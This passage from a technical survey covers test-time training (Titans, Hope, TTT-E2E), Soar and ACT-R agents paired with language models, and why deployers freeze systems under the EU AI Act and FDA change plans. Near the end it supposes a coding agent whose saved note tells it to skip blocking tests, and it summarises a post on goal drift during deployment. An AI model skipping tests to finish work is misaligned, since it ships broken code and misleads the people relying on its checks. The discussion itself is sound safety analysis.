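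The Titans models had 170 million to 760 million parameters. On the hidden-string test at 16,000 tokens, the best version found 95% to 98% of the strings, while an earlier test-time training layer found 0% to 88%, depending on the type of string. Titans also handled inputs of more than 2 million tokens and beat GPT-4 at connecting facts scattered through very long documents, though Behrouz and colleagues had fine-tuned their model for that test. *Titans Revisited* (2025), a reimplementation, found the results hard to reproduce because *Titans* was published without code and left several design choices unspecified.

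### Parts that learn at different speeds

In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in every token, while the MLP weights stay fixed during use. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) adds update rates between these extremes by using a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. For example, one might update every 1,000 tokens, the next every 10,000 and the last every 100,000. The fastest MLP adapts and forgets quickly. If it loses something useful, a slower one may still have it and can help restore it.

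Their model, Hope, puts this chain after a version of Titans that also learns, as it reads, how to form keys, values and learning rates. At 1.3 billion parameters, Hope averaged 58.0% on common-sense tests, compared with 56.8% for Titans and 53.4% for a transformer. The transformer, which uses full attention, was still better at exact recall. On the hardest type of hidden string at 16,000 tokens, the transformer found 40.8%, Hope 24.8% and Titans 21.2%. Titans' score was far lower than the earlier paper's results would suggest, though the strings and training differed.

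A translation test comes closer to learning during use. Behrouz and colleagues converted existing Llama 3 models by letting their MLPs update at several speeds, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models had to learn two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. An ordinary model using in-context learning lost most of the ability it had shown when learning each language separately. The version with three extra memory levels almost matched the ordinary model's separate scores. Fine-tuned small Hope models also kept working on documents of 10 million tokens, but the researchers caution that performance can drop significantly without fine-tuning.

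### Adding fast weights to existing models

Training a new architecture from scratch is expensive, so much of the work in 2026 tries to add fast weights to existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last matrix of a model's MLPs as the fast weights, without changing its attention mechanism. The training target for these weights contains information about the tokens that come next. Given "build with", a memory trained to reproduce the current token would return "with", whereas this one should return the flag that followed it. After some further training, Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, did better on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Updates worked best on blocks of 512 to 1,024 tokens.

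The improvement mostly disappeared on more realistic questions. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about long chat histories, and accuracy rose only from 33.4% to 33.6%. When they made the model learn more strongly from the blocks containing the answer, accuracy rose to 37.8%. Stronger updates from irrelevant blocks lowered it from 34.8% to 29.6%.

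The update rule helps explain why irrelevant text does harm. The method's loss rewards agreement with the target without measuring the remaining error, so every block changes the weights whether or not the model needed it. In the one-weight example, each reading of the same pair would add 1, so W would go to 1, 2, 3 and beyond instead of settling at 2.

Wu and colleagues fix this by scaling each update according to how strongly the block's internal state predicts the words of the user's question. Their method improved accuracy on two benchmarks with two models, but it needs the question before the model reads the input. An agent reading a build log can't predict which lines it will need later. Without a question, the method treats every block alike, so it can't choose what to keep.

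Other papers change how the model trains its fast weights or where it keeps them. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the model's internal state at the next token as the training target, since that state already reflects the context. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) adds questions during training so that the slow weights learn to form memories that will be useful later. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) trains fast-weight models to predict sequences instead of single tokens, and reports average gains on long-document tasks of 25% and 8% over standard supervised training. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) lets layers share one memory, which improved text prediction with the same amount of storage or less.

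| Design | What changes | What it learns to predict | When it updates | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training layers | A small network inside each layer | Values from keys | Every token or block | 3 billion parameters |
| TTT-E2E | MLPs in the last quarter of the network | The next token | About every 1,000 tokens | 3 billion |
| Titans | A separate memory network | Values from keys | Every token, with gradients computed in blocks | 1.3 billion |
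| Hope | A self-modifying memory and a chain of MLPs | Values from keys, and the next token | At a different interval for each part | 8 billion, converted from Llama 3 |
| In-place training | The last matrix of existing MLPs | Features of upcoming tokens | Every 512 to 1,024 tokens | 8 billion |

### The four conditions

Within a session, test-time training meets the conditions for integrating learning with performance better than in-context learning does.

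The agent's activity triggers learning because the model updates its weights on whatever it reads, without a separate decision to save anything. The drawback is that the model can get better at predicting text without getting better at its job. An hour of failed builds produces far more text than the one success, and the model trains on a misleading error message the same way it trains on any other text. TTT-E2E also trains on its own output once it has generated a full block, so an agent would learn from its wrong guesses as well as its observations.

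An agent can also use a lesson by the next cycle. If a coding agent adds 2,000 tokens each cycle, TTT-E2E would make about two updates in that cycle, and attention covers the tokens not yet used in an update. Updating after every token would be slower, because the steps can't run in parallel, and less stable, because one odd token can produce an enormous gradient. Updating in blocks much longer than 1,000 tokens made predictions worse.

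The clearest advantage of this approach is that its processing time is bounded. The 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E reads 1,000 tokens in 0.0086 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, including weight updates. Reading the input for a 2,000-token cycle therefore takes about 17 milliseconds, which is within Laird's 50-millisecond limit and doesn't increase as the session gets longer. Generating a reply takes extra time, and a model of useful size would be slower. The larger drawback is training time. On 8,000-token texts, the length used for most of its training, TTT-E2E took 3.4 times as long to train as an ordinary transformer.

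The last condition, learning throughout the activity without a separate learning phase, depends on how long the fast weights stay useful. The longest TTT-E2E tests cover about an eighth of the million tokens that a busy coding agent processes in a day. Hope's longest tests cover ten million tokens, or ten days' worth, but they use questions about planted facts rather than work in which later steps depend on earlier ones.

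Updating weights during reading makes it harder to serve many people at once. A server normally saves work by passing many users' tokens through the same weights together, but it can't do this in layers where each session has its own weights. The 760-million-parameter TTT-E2E has 88 million fast weights. At two bytes each, they take up 176 megabytes per session, or 176 gigabytes for a thousand simultaneous sessions. An ordinary transformer also stores data for each session, but the amount grows with the session's length, so fast weights may take less memory for very long sessions and more for short ones. Tandon and colleagues measured their 2.7-fold speed-up with one 128,000-token input per batch, so it doesn't show how the method performs with many users at once.

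### When the session ends

In most designs, the fast weights reset at the end of the input, so the method extends the model's working memory but doesn't produce lasting learning. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues class test-time training as a form of in-context learning because what the model has learned disappears with the context. Similarly, *Continual Learning Exam* counts test-time training as continual learning only when the agent retains useful changes across later interactions. An agent that found the build flag on Monday would start Tuesday with the same weights it had on Monday morning.

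Resetting the weights between inputs makes sense when the inputs are unrelated. The training can still be worthwhile even if it helps with only one problem. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them before attempting the original.

Keeping the updated weights can help when one experience leads into the next. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a robot arm's control network kept training on video of its workstation and improved much more when the researchers didn't reset it. A coding agent that returns to the same project every morning is in a similar position, and so would be the online-trained transformer that some researchers have proposed putting inside Soar. Hope's slower MLPs seem like a natural place to keep what it learns from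 one session to the next, but in the translation test it learned both languages and was tested on them in context, so the results don't show what it would retain in a new session.

A developer could save TTT-E2E's fast weights to disk and load them the next day, but the model would then be working outside the conditions it was trained for, because training prepares it to start each text from one particular set of weights. The saved weights would also carry over everything else the model had learned, including from its failed attempts, and a person could not find and delete individual items as they could in written notes. Unlike notes, the weights would be useless after a model upgrade.

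## Soar and ACT-R combined with language models

Soar keeps its learned rules after a session ends, whereas most test-time training methods reset their fast weights. But a Soar agent starts with only the knowledge its designers gave it, while a language model starts with a great deal. Since 2022, several groups have kept the learning mechanisms of Soar or ACT-R and added a language model.

### Asking the model when knowledge runs out

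In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks*, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2022) connected GPT-3 to a Soar agent that normally learns tasks from a human instructor, as Rosie does. The agent controlled a simulated one-armed robot and had to learn to tidy an office kitchen. It could already pick things up and open doors, but it had no information about where anything belonged. For each kind of object, it prompted GPT-3 for a goal, such as putting a plastic bottle in the recycling bin. It then searched an internal model of its actions for steps that would achieve the goal.

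When the agent accepted GPT-3's most probable answer, it achieved 54% of the goals. Some answers were to put dirty mugs in the cupboard, and others were to close a bin that had no lid. When a person approved or rejected the answers, the agent achieved every goal. The person used 360 words, compared with 603 when the agent had the same search but no language model.

In a later version, Kirk, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis*, had the agent check the answers itself. Their method, STARS, has five steps:

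1. The agent fills in a prompt template with the task, the object and its location, and retrieves several likely goals from GPT-3.
2. It simulates using each goal. It rejects a goal if it can't parse the sentence, can't see an object that the sentence mentions, or can't perform the action.
3. It sends a rejected goal back to GPT-3 with the reason, for example that the robot can't grasp a dish rack, and retrieves new ones.
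4. GPT-4 picks the most reasonable of the remaining goals. In some runs, a person then confirms or rejects it.
5. The agent plans the steps, carries them out and saves what it has learned.

| Task | Completed without checks | With STARS | With STARS and a person | Goals retrieved from GPT-3, first time | Second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen (35 objects) | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 361 | 0 |
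| Put away groceries (15 objects) | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% | 177 | 0 |
| Organise an office (12 objects) | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 206 | 0 |

The checks mattered because, in the kitchen, more than 70% of the answers were not feasible for the robot, and only 13% were both feasible and what the user wanted. But checking could not supply facts the robot lacked, such as which dishes were clean and which were dirty. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a few assumptions, including that dishes on the table were dirty, the completion rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

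STARS more than tripled the number of tokens used for the kitchen task, to about 140,000, but the agent needed them only once. When it repeated the same task, it needed only a two-word instruction and made no calls to a language model. A person had overseen the choice of goals in the first run. The repeat shows that the agent retains what it learned, but not how much its number of queries would fall in a job that keeps changing.

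### What chunking saves

Chunking can't compile away a query to a language model, because the query is an interaction with something outside Soar. The kitchen agent therefore stores the goal as declarative knowledge, as it does when it learns a goal from an instructor's sentence. Chunking then compiles the planning that follows into rules for choosing actions. These rules can transfer to other objects. Once the agent had learned to put a plate in the dishwasher, it could do the same with a metal fork without planning again.

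Soar doesn't store the goal automatically, so the designers wrote rules to do it. A list of goals in a memory file would hold the same information, but a language agent has to call its model to use the list, while the Soar agent applies a stored goal without a model call.

CogRec (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a recommender system, turns the model's answer into a rule more directly. When Soar can't choose between items, it queries the DeepSeek-V3 model, and a converter turns the reasons in the reply into the conditions of a new rule. For example, the model might recommend *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The resulting rule proposes any candidate in a genre the user prefers.

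Hu and colleagues also tested the system without chunking. Calls to the model stayed frequent, whereas with chunking they fell and levelled off. The recommendations were also almost as poor as those from DeepSeek-V3 alone, although even with chunking, CogRec was only slightly better. On a set of film ratings, CogRec included the correct film in its top ten recommendations 31.2% of the time, compared with 29.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

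CogRec's shortcut loses much of chunking's reliability because the rule's conditions come from the language model's explanation of its answer instead of a trace of the reasoning. That explanation may leave out whatever determined the answer. The film rule is already too general. If a user had two cyberpunk films to choose from, it would propose both and produce another tie.

### The build flag with a language model

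Suppose the Soar agent with the failing build can query a language model in the way STARS does.

1. The plain build command fails. The agent has no rule that proposes anything else and no memory of a successful build, so it reaches an impasse.
2. It sends the model the error message and the commands it has tried, and asks for several possible fixes. The model can't know what this project requires, since no documentation mentions it, but it may know that the compiler has such a flag.
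3. The agent rejects fixes that involve missing files or tools. The flag passes this check, but so do clearing the cache and trying an older compiler, because the check covers only whether the agent can carry out a fix.
4. The agent tries the remaining fixes until the build succeeds with the flag.
5. Soar records the success as an episode. At the next build the agent recalls it, and chunking turns that recall into a rule, as it did without a language model.

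The language model saves time in the first hour if it suggests the flag early, but it doesn't change how the agent learns from the success. A build is easier than a kitchen in one respect, because its outcome shows which suggestion was right, while only a person could tell the robot where to put the mugs. But it is also harder, because the build agent has no model of what the compiler will do comparable to the internal model of its actions that the robot could use to plan, which gave chunking some reasoning to compile.

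Once the rule exists, the agent stops querying the language model about this build. This saves tokens, but the agent would keep acting on an old model's answer even after a much better model became available.

### Training a transformer on the agent's experience

The language model stays frozen in all these designs. By contrast, *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2023) suggests giving Soar a transformer that trains while the agent acts. The transformer would take in changes to working memory rather than text, and learn to predict the next changes, which represent what the agent will perceive, think or do. Soar's rules could then use these predictions to plan or to detect unusual events.

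Soar's other memories would remain. Episodic memory would still store exactly what the agent had promised somebody, while the transformer would generalise across episodes to predict what such promises usually involve. The transformer could also learn to predict the effects of the agent's own actions, which Soar can't yet do automatically.

The proposal contains no experiment, and it lists five challenges:

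- Transformers take a sequence of tokens, but Soar's working memory is a graph in which many things can change at once.
- Transformers normally train on large batches. Training on each experience as it arrives might not settle on good weights and could cause catastrophic forgetting.
- The agent has to know what to do with the predictions, and designers may have to write that knowledge in.
- The agent has each experience only once, and a reasonable period of activity may not provide enough data.
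- The transformer has to keep up with the world, both in answering and in training. Soar's design helps here, because it can carry on while a slower memory works in the background.

The shortage of experience could be serious. A robot that works eight hours a day at 50 milliseconds per cycle completes 576,000 cycles a day. If each cycle yielded ten tokens' worth of changes, an invented figure, the robot would produce roughly 2 billion tokens a year. A language model trained on 2 trillion tokens has seen about a thousand times as much data. Laird and colleagues expect their transformer to be much smaller than a language model, but much of the robot's experience would also be repetitive.

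Test-time training has since made fast, incremental updates look more feasible, at least for text. But a Soar agent would need those updates to accumulate for months without damaging earlier knowledge.

Alternatively, Laird and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn while it is inactive, replaying the day's episodes to fine-tune the transformer, and rely on Soar's other mechanisms while working. In Kongsilp's nightly training, agents got worse after mistaking failures for successes. Laird's proposal avoids this problem because the transformer can be trained to predict what happened next without anyone judging whether it was a success. Without that judgment, however, the transformer would learn what the agent tends to do, which may not be what it should do.

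Joshi and Ustun (2023), in *Augmenting Cognitive Architectures with Large Language Models*, propose a design, also untested, in which an impasse triggers a query to a frozen language model. The architecture would learn "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that take the place of words in the prompt, and associate them with particular actions. The agent would gradually get better at querying the model without retraining it.

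### Rules written by a language model

A language model can also write an agent's rules in advance. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model*, Zhu and Simmons (2024) did this for a robot in simulated kitchens, using their own architecture with features of both ACT-R and Soar. When no rule applied during training, GPT-4 chose an action, described the general principle behind it and turned that description into code. Training on five hand-picked kinds of task produced 27 rules.

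In a kitchen it hadn't trained in, the agent completed all 45 test tasks, compared with 44 when GPT-4 chose every action. GPT-4 used an average of about 103,000 tokens to slice an object, while the agent with rules used none. The agent needed GPT-4 only for three searches for objects that weren't there. Zhu and Simmons turned off rule writing for these tests, so they measured how well the existing rules transfer to a new kitchen but didn't measure learning during the tests.

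The comparison also leaves out the tokens that GPT-4 used to write the rules. At about 5,000 tokens per query and three queries per rule, 27 rules would take around 400,000 tokens, about the same number as four slicing tasks. Revising the rules would add to this, but an agent that did the same kinds of task every day would soon save that many tokens.

Fixed rules also made the agent less flexible. One rule was to move an object from the countertop to an empty container. This is reasonable for a single object, but the agent did it every time, so each object got a separate cabinet. The agent took 7.5 steps on average to clear a countertop, compared with 5.1 for GPT-4, which decided case by case and often put several objects in the same cabinet.

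Language models can write rules for the standard architectures too. In *Synergistic Integration of Large Language Models and Cognitive Architectures for Robust AI* (2023), Romero, Zimmerman and colleagues had ChatGPT write an ACT-R rule for choosing a bus route in snow and heavy traffic. The rule did what they had asked but had redundant parts, and they found it unclear how a model could keep a large set of such rules consistent. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar rules from natural language.

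### ACT-R as a source of training data

LLM-ACTR moves knowledge in the opposite direction, from a cognitive architecture into a language model. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) built an ACT-R model of a factory manager who has to shorten one of two production stages with as few extra defects as possible. Over 15 or 16 trials, reinforcement learning moves the simulated manager from a novice's strategy towards an expert's. The researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to predict 2,012 of the simulated manager's decisions.

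The fine-tuned model matched ACT-R's choice in 66% of unseen cases, compared with 36% for the original model and 48% for random guessing. These figures measure agreement with a simulated manager, not the quality of the decisions. Fine-tuning may have contributed little, because a simple classifier that used the original model's internal state reached 64% in a similar test. In a preliminary experiment, adding ACT-R's detailed reasoning traces did not significantly improve the results. ACT-R learns from each decision in this system, but the language model is trained once and then stays fixed, so it doesn't gain ACT-R's ability to keep learning.

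### Hand-built parts and missing comparisons

Fan and Lan's review found no system that connects an impasse, a substate and a compiled rule. Kirk and colleagues' agent gets that connection from Soar, but it also relies on a language parser, models of its actions, a list of which objects it can grasp and carefully written prompts. Zhu and Simmons's agent needed a hand-picked training programme and ready-made functions for moving and grasping. Language models may do some of this work. In *Eliciting Problem Specifications via Large Language Models*, Wray, Kirk and Laird (2024) used them to turn a plain description of a type of problem into a specification that an existing reasoning system can use, a task that people generally do.

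The tests are also small. Kirk and colleagues' three later tasks involve 58 different objects, Zhu and Simmons's agent has 27 rules, and CogRec starts with about 500. Doorenbos measured the slowdown in systems with 10,000 to 100,000 learned rules, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether a hybrid agent would run into the utility problem after months of work.

Neither study shows whether rules are better than notes, because neither tested a language agent with a memory file. When GPT-4 chose every action in Zhu and Simmons's tests, it kept no lessons from earlier tasks, so the savings show the value of keeping answers in some form. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of their own agent. Both studies also used models that are now several generations old. A current model would probably give fewer unusable answers, which weakens the case for elaborate checks but not for saving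 the results.

Zhu and Simmons add that their method works only for decisions that someone can put into words, which makes it hard to apply to skills like sculpting. Patel's objection to written notes therefore also applies to rules that a language model writes.

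## Locked and continuously adapting systems: why deployers freeze

Many deployers who could let a system keep learning instead run a locked system, which responds to the same input in the same way until its maker releases a new version. A continuously adapting system changes as it works, so it may later respond differently to the same input. Even Soar's users have often switched learning off to keep the program's behaviour understandable.

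### The tested version stays in use

Test results describe the version tested, and even a small update can change many individual results. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating neural networks that plan how a car drives, measured this in simulation. Updates to one planner reversed the outcome, from success to failure or vice versa, in 26–29% of the scenarios outside the group it was learning. The overall success rate in those scenarios fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

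Suppose an update reverses the planner's outcome in 270 of 1,000 scenarios but lowers its success rate by only three points. The planner now fails in 150 scenarios it used to handle and succeeds in 120 where it used to fail. An engineer who checks only the average sees a small decline and misses the 150 new failures.

Whether an update appears to have made a system worse also depends on which earlier version it is compared with. Researchers usually measure forgetting by comparing the final network with the network just after it learned each group of scenarios. On that measure, *ContinualDrive* found no detectable forgetting in one type of simulated driving. But the final networks scored 0.135 lower than the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual measure missed most of this decline because it happened while the networks were learning the new scenarios.

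Other systems may depend on the old version too. *Continual Learning in Practice* (2019) points out that replacing even a poor model can be too risky if the systems that use its outputs are calibrated to it. For language models, the keynote talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* says that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, fixed base model.

### Faults are easier to reproduce

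When a locked system fails, its maker can load the same version, give it the same input and look for the cause. A language model's output is partly random, so one attempt may not reproduce the failure, but a hundred attempts will show roughly how often it happens. If the system keeps learning, the version that failed may no longer exist an hour later. The maker then needs a saved copy of that version, or has to replay everything the system had learned from, in the original order.

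Saving those copies can take a lot of space. The 760-million-parameter test-time training model described earlier has 176 megabytes of fast weights and updates them about every 1,000 tokens. An agent that processes a million tokens a day would produce about 1,000 versions daily, or 176 gigabytes. Saving only the text takes a few megabytes, but the replay then has to reproduce every update exactly. A memory file is much easier to handle because ordinary version-control software can store every edit.

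### One set of weights can serve many users

Personal adapters, like the fast weights in test-time training, make it harder for a server to process many users' requests together. If each of a million users has an adapter of 100 megabytes, storing them takes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 100\ \text{MB} = 100\ \text{TB}$$

| What each user has | Size per user | Size for a million users |
|---|---|---|
| A memory index at Claude Code's loading limit | 25 KB | 25 GB |
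| An adapter | 100 MB | 100 TB |
| Fast weights for the 760-million-parameter model | 176 MB | 176 TB |
| A full copy of a model with 10 billion weights | 20 GB | 20,000 TB |

A large company can afford 100 terabytes of disk space. The harder problem is getting the right weights to the processor fast enough. Suppose a server uses the 10-billion-weight model to generate the next token for 100 users at once. If they share the same weights, the server reads 20 gigabytes from the chip's memory for all of them. Adding a personal adapter for each user raises this to 30 gigabytes, while giving each user a full copy of the model raises it to 2,000. Personal adapters are therefore feasible with some extra memory traffic, but personal copies of a large model are not.

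Training and testing add to the cost. If updating one adapter takes one minute on a chip, updating a million every day keeps about 694 chips running around the clock. Testing each new adapter for ten minutes would take ten times as many chips, whereas a shared model needs one round of tests no matter how many people use it.

These drawbacks come from giving each user separate weights, so a system can avoid them and still learn. Cursor does this by training one model on the reactions of all its users.

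### Private data stays separate

Pooled training puts what the model learns from one customer's work into weights that all customers use. If the training data contains the name of an unreleased product, the model might reveal it to a competitor, whereas a note in a memory file stays in one account.

Personal adapters also keep each customer's data separate. Kongsilp notes that a small model can train on the user's own device, so the data never has to leave it. But the maker then can't easily check what the model has learned, and a large model has to run elsewhere.

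### Responsibility is clearer

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, who uses it. If anyone other than the provider makes a major change to a system the Act classes as high-risk, that person or company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a regulatory think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

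This works well when one party deliberately changes the system. When a recruitment system learns from a retailer's hiring decisions, it is less clear who made the change, because the original provider designed the learning method but the retailer made the decisions it learned from. With a locked system, the provider is responsible for the version it released and the retailer for how it uses that version.

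### Planned changes to medical devices

Medical device regulators have had to decide how to handle software that changes after approval. Ketryx's *A Complete Guide to the FDA’s AI/ML Guidance for Medical Devices* makes the same distinction between locked and adaptive algorithms. The FDA, the US regulator, now offers an option between the two, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and the FDA reviews them in advance.

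Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) reports that the agency published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The agency published a newer version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts. A hypothetical program that detects irregular heartbeats can illustrate them.

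1. The planned changes: every three months, the manufacturer will retrain the program on new recordings from the same type of monitor.
2. The method for developing, validating and introducing them: the manufacturer will test each new version on 5,000 recordings that it never uses for training. It will release the version only if the program still detects at least 95% of irregular heartbeats and does no worse for any age group.
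3. The impact assessment: retraining might make the program miss rare conditions, so the test recordings include extra examples of them.

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the manufacturer can release each version the plan covers without another application. Other changes may still need one, and the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). In this example, using the program on a different type of monitor would fall outside the plan.

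Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff capture usable ultrasound images of the heart, has such a plan. The FDA authorised the device in February 2020.

Under a plan like the one for the heartbeat program, the device learns from experience but is locked between releases. Such a plan suits updates every few months much better than learning on every cycle, because nobody can run a test on 5,000 recordings every 50 milliseconds. The manufacturer also has to know in advance what kind of thing the system will learn, which is easier for a heartbeat detector than for a general-purpose agent.

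A change plan for one device can also miss how the change affects other devices. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses software to estimate each patient's risk before surgery. A second program uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The first program's maker retrains it on newer patients, as its change plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the other two programs now receive estimates with a different distribution from those they were validated on, so the alarms may become less reliable even though their software hasn't changed.

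### Learning after release under the EU AI Act

The AI Act allows systems to learn after release. Its definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" (reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of medical devices.

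*Article 15*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. Developers must also mitigate any such feedback loops that remain.

Suppose a retailer's recruitment system wrongly ranks applicants from one town below equally good applicants from elsewhere. The retailer hires few of them, so it has few records of people from that town doing the job well. If the system learns from those records, it may rank the next applicants from the town even lower. A locked system would repeat the original mistake without making it worse. But this feedback loop can still form slowly if the provider trains the next version on the same records.

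Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Article 43*, in the European Commission's edition, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the first assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

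This exception resembles the FDA's change plans. The FDA reviews manufacturers' plans, but under the Act, providers of recruitment systems and most other listed high-risk uses carry out their own assessments. CERRE points out that providers therefore face a strategic choice about how broadly to scope the first assessment. A broad scope leaves room for more learning later but requires the provider to assess more possible changes at the start. Performance changes from online learning also have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

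*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It changed another part of Article 43 but did not change the exception for planned learning. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

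The same regulation gives providers a legal reason to freeze their systems. If a type of high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements take effect, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design. A provider that starts selling a recruitment system in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Regular retraining could end the exemption if a regulator considered the result a significant change. Providers may therefore freeze a system to avoid a new assessment, so the fact that a system is frozen is not evidence that it is safe.

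### Learning in flight

Aviation is stricter. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published guidance for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. It is meant for models that developers train before approval and leave unchanged in operation, so it offers no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight.

Neural networks are already hard to check by the usual methods for aircraft software. Engineers normally measure whether their tests have run every part of a program. In a neural network, every input activates all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing. Engineers must instead rely on evidence of how developers trained the network and how the finished version performs. Further learning in flight would weaken both kinds of evidence.

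The AI Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation's own rules. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include Article 15's provision on feedback loops but not Article 43's exception for planned changes, so aviation regulators would have to create their own procedure for updating an approved system that learns.

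### What freezing costs

A locked system can become less accurate as conditions change around it. *Continual Learning in Practice* calls this a critical flaw in the usual approach of testing software only when it goes into use. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, which a locked system may fail to do.

How much a system loses by being frozen depends on what it predicts. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) compared a fixed forecasting model with several that kept learning. The fixed model was competitive at some wind-speed forecasts but clearly worse at forecasting temperature and fine-particle pollution.

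There is also evidence from factories that continued learning helps. A November 2026 study measured a benefit in Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations over five years. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested models that estimate the properties of semiconductor wafers from production data. Its method keeps a stable main model and adjusts two small adapters as each wafer arrives. On data from two real production processes, this method had the best average rank in a comparison that included both fixed and continuously updated models.

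Less frequent updates can also help. *Trimming the Risk* (2024) retrained systems that inspect glass bottles and printed popsicle sticks. The systems labelled new images themselves, and a filter removed all but 8% of the wrongly labelled ones from the training data. Retraining improved results on production data by up to 14% without worsening them on the original test images. The researchers checked each updated model on both recent and original images, much as a change plan might require.

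These are all prediction models, not agents, and their makers can usually check later whether a prediction was right. Even so, *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for industrial inspection, warns that systems that keep learning can accumulate errors if nobody monitors changes in production, and recommends regular audits and human checks.

A simple calculation shows why occasional updates may be enough. Suppose a frozen system loses d points of accuracy each month, and its maker restores the full accuracy every m months. Its average loss is then

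$$\frac{d \times m}{2}$$

If d is 1, yearly updates leave an average loss of 6 points, while monthly updates reduce it to half a point. Learning on every cycle could recover at most that half point. But the calculation assumes slow, steady change. If a factory replaces a sensor overnight, a frozen model may be badly wrong for the rest of the month. Language agents are better protected against such sudden changes because they can notice one in their context and write a note about it.

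### Whether a frozen model with a memory file is locked

In a language agent with a frozen model and a growing memory file, only the model is locked in the sense used here. Once the agent has saved a note about the build flag, it responds differently to the same request, even though nobody has released a new version.

This arrangement keeps much of what deployers want from freezing. All users can share the same weights, and each user's notes can stay private. To reproduce a fault, the maker can load the same model with a saved copy of the notes. But once the notes change, the system in use is no longer the one that was tested. Even 30 notes, each either present or absent, allow about a billion different memory files, too many to test.

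The AI Act applies to the whole system, not just the model, and its text supports two ways of treating the notes. The Act, in Osborne Clarke's edition, defines training data as data a developer uses to fit a system's learnable parameters, and input data as data a system receives or acquires and bases its output on. A note fits the definition of input data. Under this interpretation, reading its own notes changes a recruitment agent no more than reading a new CV does.

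Recital 128 of the EU AI Act describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", and an agent can do this by changing its notes as well as its weights. CERRE lists revised system prompts, new data sources and agent scaffolding (parts of the harness) among the changes that may affect compliance. A memory file works much like a system prompt that the agent edits itself.

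It would make sense to treat notes according to their effect on decisions. A note that an applicant can start in March only records a fact about one case, but a note to prefer applicants without career breaks could change who gets an interview as much as retraining the model would. A provider could plan for this in its first assessment by specifying what the agent may save and excluding any note that alters the selection criteria. The harness would then have to enforce those limits, because the model might not follow them.

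Most coding agents don't face these questions, because fixing a build is not a high-risk use. CERRE observes that general-purpose systems also usually lack an initial conformity assessment to compare later versions with. The maker and deployer of the agent in the build-flag example therefore have to decide for themselves when the growth of its memory file warrants new tests.

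## How an agent's behaviour can change as it learns in deployment

Suppose the coding agent with the troublesome build adds another note to its memory file: "When tests block a build, skip them. The user was happy with this." The note is true of a prototype whose tests didn't matter, but in a payment system it could lead the agent to ship broken code. The agent's weights and instructions haven't changed, but it now prioritizes finishing over checking.

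*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, describes three ways that learning in deployment could change an agent's goals. The agent could train on work that nobody selected for training, keep the conclusions of its own reflection, or pick up goals from other agents through shared memory. Most experiments study the first of these. They measure behaviour, such as how often an agent refuses harmful requests, but a change in behaviour doesn't prove that the agent has a new goal.

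### Learning from unselected work

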